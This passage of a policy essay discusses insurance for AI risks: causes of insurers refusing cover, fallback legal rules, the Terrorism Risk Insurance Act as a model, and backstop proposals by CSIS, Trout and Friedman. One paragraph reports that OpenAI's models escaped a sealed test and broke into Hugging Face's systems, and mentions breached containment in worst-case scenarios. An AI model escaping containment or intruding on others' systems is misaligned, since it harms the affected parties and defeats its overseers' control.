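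Weil defends the surcharge for hard-to-judge systems as a tax on opacity. This is persuasive when the developer could make its system easier to assess, but less so when secrecy is itself a precaution. Anthropic, for example, limited its Mythos model to vetted users because of the model's hacking ability. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Giving insurers' own testers access to restricted models would solve part of that problem.

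### Four reasons to refuse

In March 2026 insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was using missiles, drones and mines to stop ships. In 2012 tankers lost their cover because of sanctions on Iran, although they were no more dangerous than before. An official who knew only that tankers were uninsured could not have known whether the danger had increased.

With AI, an insurer's refusal probably has one or more of four causes.

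| Cause | What a regulator would see | What should bring offers back |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is dangerous | Safer competitors can still buy cover | The firm fixes a known fault |
| Data are missing | Careful and careless firms receive the same refusal | Outside tests, or a few years of claims reports |
| Capital is scarce | Insurers also cut unrelated liability cover, usually after heavy losses | A higher price, or the return of reinsurers |
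| Accumulation | Insurers accept a few users of a model and refuse the rest | A cap on what an insurer pays in total for one shared fault |

A regulator could test for these causes by asking brokers to seek quotes for a standard contractor, then to seek new quotes with one feature changed at a time. If nobody will insure the contractor, but five insurers make offers once the law caps their total payments for a shared fault, accumulation was the obstacle. The regulator could also require insurers to give written reasons for refusals, though an insurer short of capital may blame the applicant instead.

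The causes can overlap. On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Weil points out that the worst scenarios would also involve weakened safeguards and breached containment. The danger was therefore real, but a standard exclusion could apply to a restaurant's booking agent as well as to a model undergoing hacking tests, so it is little evidence of the risk of either.

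Missing data does not show that a system is safe. Sweepers can reasonably operate while claims data accumulates, because each accident injures a few people at most, although a defective update could cause many accidents. Waiting for claims is a poor way to learn about a model that might help someone start a pandemic. If every insurer refuses to cover such a model, a public safety agency should examine it and decide whether it may operate. Otherwise insurers, whose main concern is their own losses, make that decision by default.

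### Six fallback rules

The table sets out what a law could provide when cover disappears. The thresholds and periods are illustrative.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | How it ends | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | The firm's security lapses | Nobody, because the rule is automatic | The firm finds cover | Insurers threaten to leave unless legislators weaken liability |
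| Suspend the duty | Fewer than three unrelated insurers offer the required cover | The regulator | After 12 months, unless the regulator repeats its finding | Firms stop looking for cover and lobby for extensions |
| Accept other security | Insurers offer less than the required limit | The regulator, which approves each form of security | Insurers again offer the full limit | Firms pledge assets that the same disaster would make worthless |
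| Require insurers to offer cover | An insurer sells general liability policies | The legislature | The statute expires | Insurers quote absurd prices |
| Share out refused applicants | Three insurers have refused a firm | A bureau funded by insurers | An insurer accepts the firm voluntarily | Insurers refuse ordinary customers so that competitors share the losses |
| State insurance or backstop | Private cover is missing, or losses pass a threshold | A minister or public agency | The scheme expires, or its threshold rises until it no longer matters | Insurers underprice, expecting the public to pay for large losses |

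Even a rule that stops the activity needs a transition period. A clinic that relies on a diagnostic model cannot retrain its staff at once, so switching the model off immediately might harm more patients than running it for another month.

A fund financed by a levy on contractors could pay victims while the insurance requirement is suspended. Suppose 200 contractors keep operating, and each has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs EUR 600,000. Expected claims are EUR 1.2 million a year, so a levy of EUR 6,000 per contractor would cover them on average. Three accidents in one year would cost EUR 1.8 million, and the fund would need a loan from the state. A defective update that reached every sweeper would lead to far more claims than the fund could pay.

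Forcing insurers to accept applicants they have refused helps when insurers have enough capital but are unwilling to risk it. A bureau could assign these applicants by market share, so that an insurer with 30% of the market took 30 of every 100. This spreads the losses among insurers but doesn't make them less likely to occur together. If insurers lack capital, forcing them to accept applicants may weaken companies that also owe money to injured workers and homeowners.

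A duty to offer cover also needs some control on price, but a price set too low drives insurers out of the market. The United States addressed this in terrorism insurance by combining a duty to offer cover with a promise of federal money.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Webel (2022), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, describes how terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 2001. Reinsurers had borne the heaviest losses. They had no public data or models for pricing another attack, so they largely withdrew. The insurers that dealt directly with businesses followed, and most state regulators let them exclude terrorism, as insurers had long excluded war. Congress feared wider economic damage because some property, energy and transport deals required the cover, although Webel calls the evidence of such damage largely anecdotal.

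State regulators are now approving AI exclusions in much the same way.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can decline it. The federal government shares the largest losses and charges insurers no premium in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The following example uses the main amounts for 2025 from the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

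Suppose an attack causes $10 billion of insured losses, and one insurer owes $3 billion of that. The year before, that insurer collected $5 billion in premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers.

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Losses must exceed $5 million, a threshold that insured losses from the 2013 Boston bombing did not reach.
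2. Insured losses from certified attacks must pass the trigger of $200 million for the year.
3. The insurer pays a deductible of 20% of the previous year's premiums, which is $1 billion.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining $2 billion, or $1.6 billion. The insurer pays the other $400 million, so the attack costs it $1.4 billion in total.
5. The government later recovers 140% of what it paid through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. If it paid only this insurer, it collects $2.24 billion. Full recovery is compulsory only when industry losses stay below a yearly threshold, which was $42.7 billion in 2022.
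6. If insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays nothing towards the excess, and insurers do not have to cover it either.

The market recovered under this arrangement. Webel reports that about 78% of commercial customers bought terrorism cover in 2019, and that it cost about 1.7% of total premiums for the types of insurance involved. But the government has never had to pay, so nobody knows how well certification and recovery would work.

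Congress has also reduced the government's share of the risk. A 2015 law gradually raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85% to 80%. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the market remained stable as insurers took on more exposure.

Ending the programme has proved harder. Congress meant it to last three years and has extended it four times. It lapsed for 12 days before Congress renewed it in January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*. It currently expires on 31 December 2027. The Senate voted on 28 September 2026 to extend it to 2034, but the House had passed a different bill in June (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text since. A one-year policy sold in July 2027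 would run past the current expiry date, so insurers need to know well before that date whether the programme will be extended.

TRIA would need substantial changes to work for AI. It excludes professional liability, medical malpractice and commercial motor insurance, so it would not apply to many of the policies that might pay for bad advice, a wrong diagnosis or a driverless lorry's crash. Certification would also be harder, because officials can usually identify a bombing quickly but might need months to trace thousands of scattered losses to one model. Even for terrorism, GAO found that some insurers disagreed with the Treasury about which losses count towards the trigger.

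The Act can apply to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but an accidental software fault would not qualify. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the Act's programme does not suit cyber risk and proposed a separate federal reinsurance scheme.

### A backstop that waits for data

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI but introduce it in stages. Incident reporting would come first, along with a national map of the losses that insurers exclude. Congress would then use this information to set the thresholds. As in the nuclear scheme, private cover would pay first, an industry fund second and the government last.

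*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry report, argues that a layered promise of this kind would protect against a sudden withdrawal of cover. A government that commits in advance can also demand something in return, such as better security, more transparency or a contribution to the cost.

Abraham and another insurance law scholar, Catherine Sharkey, doubt that the problem is serious. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and that a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a promise of public money can affect behaviour before anyone claims it. TRIA has never paid out, yet CSIS itself repeats a warning that TRIA works as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking.

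If Congress waited for incident data before passing a backstop, and insurers withdrew during the first year of reporting, it would have neither the data nor a backstop. Congress could pass a temporary backstop in advance, perhaps capped at $5 billion and limited to one year. The thresholds would be guesswork, but the cap would limit the cost of getting them wrong.

### Government cover priced by a survey

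*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers directly against disasters too large for private insurance. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The scheme would not use private insurers, so their withdrawal could not stop it.

The fee would depend on risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and experts would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion, and the experts put the chance that a training run of a given size causes it at one in 1,000. The fee for that risk would be $500 million. Research that halved the estimated chance would cut the fee for the next run by $250 million.

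The survey would include developers, who know most about their own systems but would benefit from a low estimate. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

For example, respondents might predict on average that 30% will put the chance of a disaster above one in 1,000, when 45% do. Only the respondents in that 45% earn a reward. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the whole group predicts.

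This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest too, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Colluders would face heavy fines, and whistleblowers would receive rewards.

The method can reward experts for honest answers, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. A survey of American insurers in August 2001 would probably have produced an honest estimate of terrorism losses that was far too low.

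Trout criticises the fees in the nuclear scheme because the government based them on each plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running a plant more safely. His own proposal could have a similar flaw. He recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He only briefly mentions individual fees for developers, and without them a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same to train equally large models.

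Part of the money would fund safety research, with a public top-up that favours projects backed by several developers. Under the formula Trout cites, a project would receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but no top-up if a single developer gave $4 million. He also wants the programme either to have an expiry date or to return the risk gradually to private firms.

### Making competitors pay

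Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. He borrows the idea from US state guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer becomes insolvent. A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

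Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $30 billion of harm. It pays everything it has, and its four competitors owe the other $20 billion. If the formula gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion.

Friedman expects developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits, because each would have money at stake in the others' conduct. They might also form a mutual to insure against the new liability. But developers keep many of their methods secret, so a competitor may not be able to spot carelessness in time. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make cooperation easier, but this carries the same risk as a developers' mutual, that it could shut out newcomers.

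The scheme needs no outside insurer, so it could still pay victims after insurers withdraw. But unless a legislature says that the scheme counts as security, developers could still be in breach of their duty to insure. Victims could also go partly unpaid if a competitor can't cover its share. If the smallest competitor owes $2 billion but has only $500 million, victims lose $1.5 billion.

In Friedman's simplest version, competitors start paying when the responsible developer can pay no more. He worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass the developer's staff and technology to someone less scrupulous, so he considers other triggers, including a fixed sum and a decision by a public authority. An earlier trigger would let the responsible developer keep some of its assets while its competitors paid, so he suggests treating their payments as loans to it.

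### China's measures

China is trying to expand cover before a shortage develops. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, according to CSIS. The guidelines make AI one of several priority sectors for specialised policies and call for a national system of risk reserves. The first pilot zones are the region around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

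CSIS reports that technology insurance premiums in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. That growth came before the guidelines and covers many technologies besides AI, so it is not evidence that the measures work. The state also controls China's major insurers and can direct them to sell cover, which most other governments can't do. If the policies are underpriced, the state may bear the losses anyway.

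### Do backstops encourage risk-taking?

A backstop can weaken the incentive to prevent large losses. Once the insurer in the terrorism example has paid its $1 billion deductible, another $100 million of losses costs it only $20 million. It would save money by skipping a $50 million inspection programme certain to prevent those losses.

One reply is that insurers still bear substantial losses. The insurer in the example pays $1.4 billion of its $3 billion in losses, and it would pay all of any loss below its deductible. This protects the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents but does much less for catastrophes, which are the reason for having a backstop.

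Recovering the money afterwards protects taxpayers but does little to encourage care. TRIA's surcharges fall on commercial policyholders generally, so the insurers and customers that took the fewest precautions pay no more than others. Friedman's loans are better targeted because the developer that caused the harm must repay them if it survives.

Fees charged in advance could do more, since a developer would save money by reducing its risk before anything went wrong. But the fees would have to reflect each developer's own conduct, which is the weakest part of Trout's proposal. The conditions suggested in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* may be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a developer has installed a required safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes.

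Trout's best reply is that governments already act as insurers of last resort. They cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, so a compulsory scheme at least charges firms for a rescue they may expect anyway. This argument is convincing for frontier developers but much weaker for the sweeper contractor, which no minister would feel obliged to rescue.

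Some losses would exceed any backstop. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 160 times TRIA's yearly cap. Congress could raise the cap, but Trout acknowledges that even governments could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe. No policy, fund or public guarantee could compensate the victims of such a disaster, so whether a developer may take the risk should not depend on whether it has cover.
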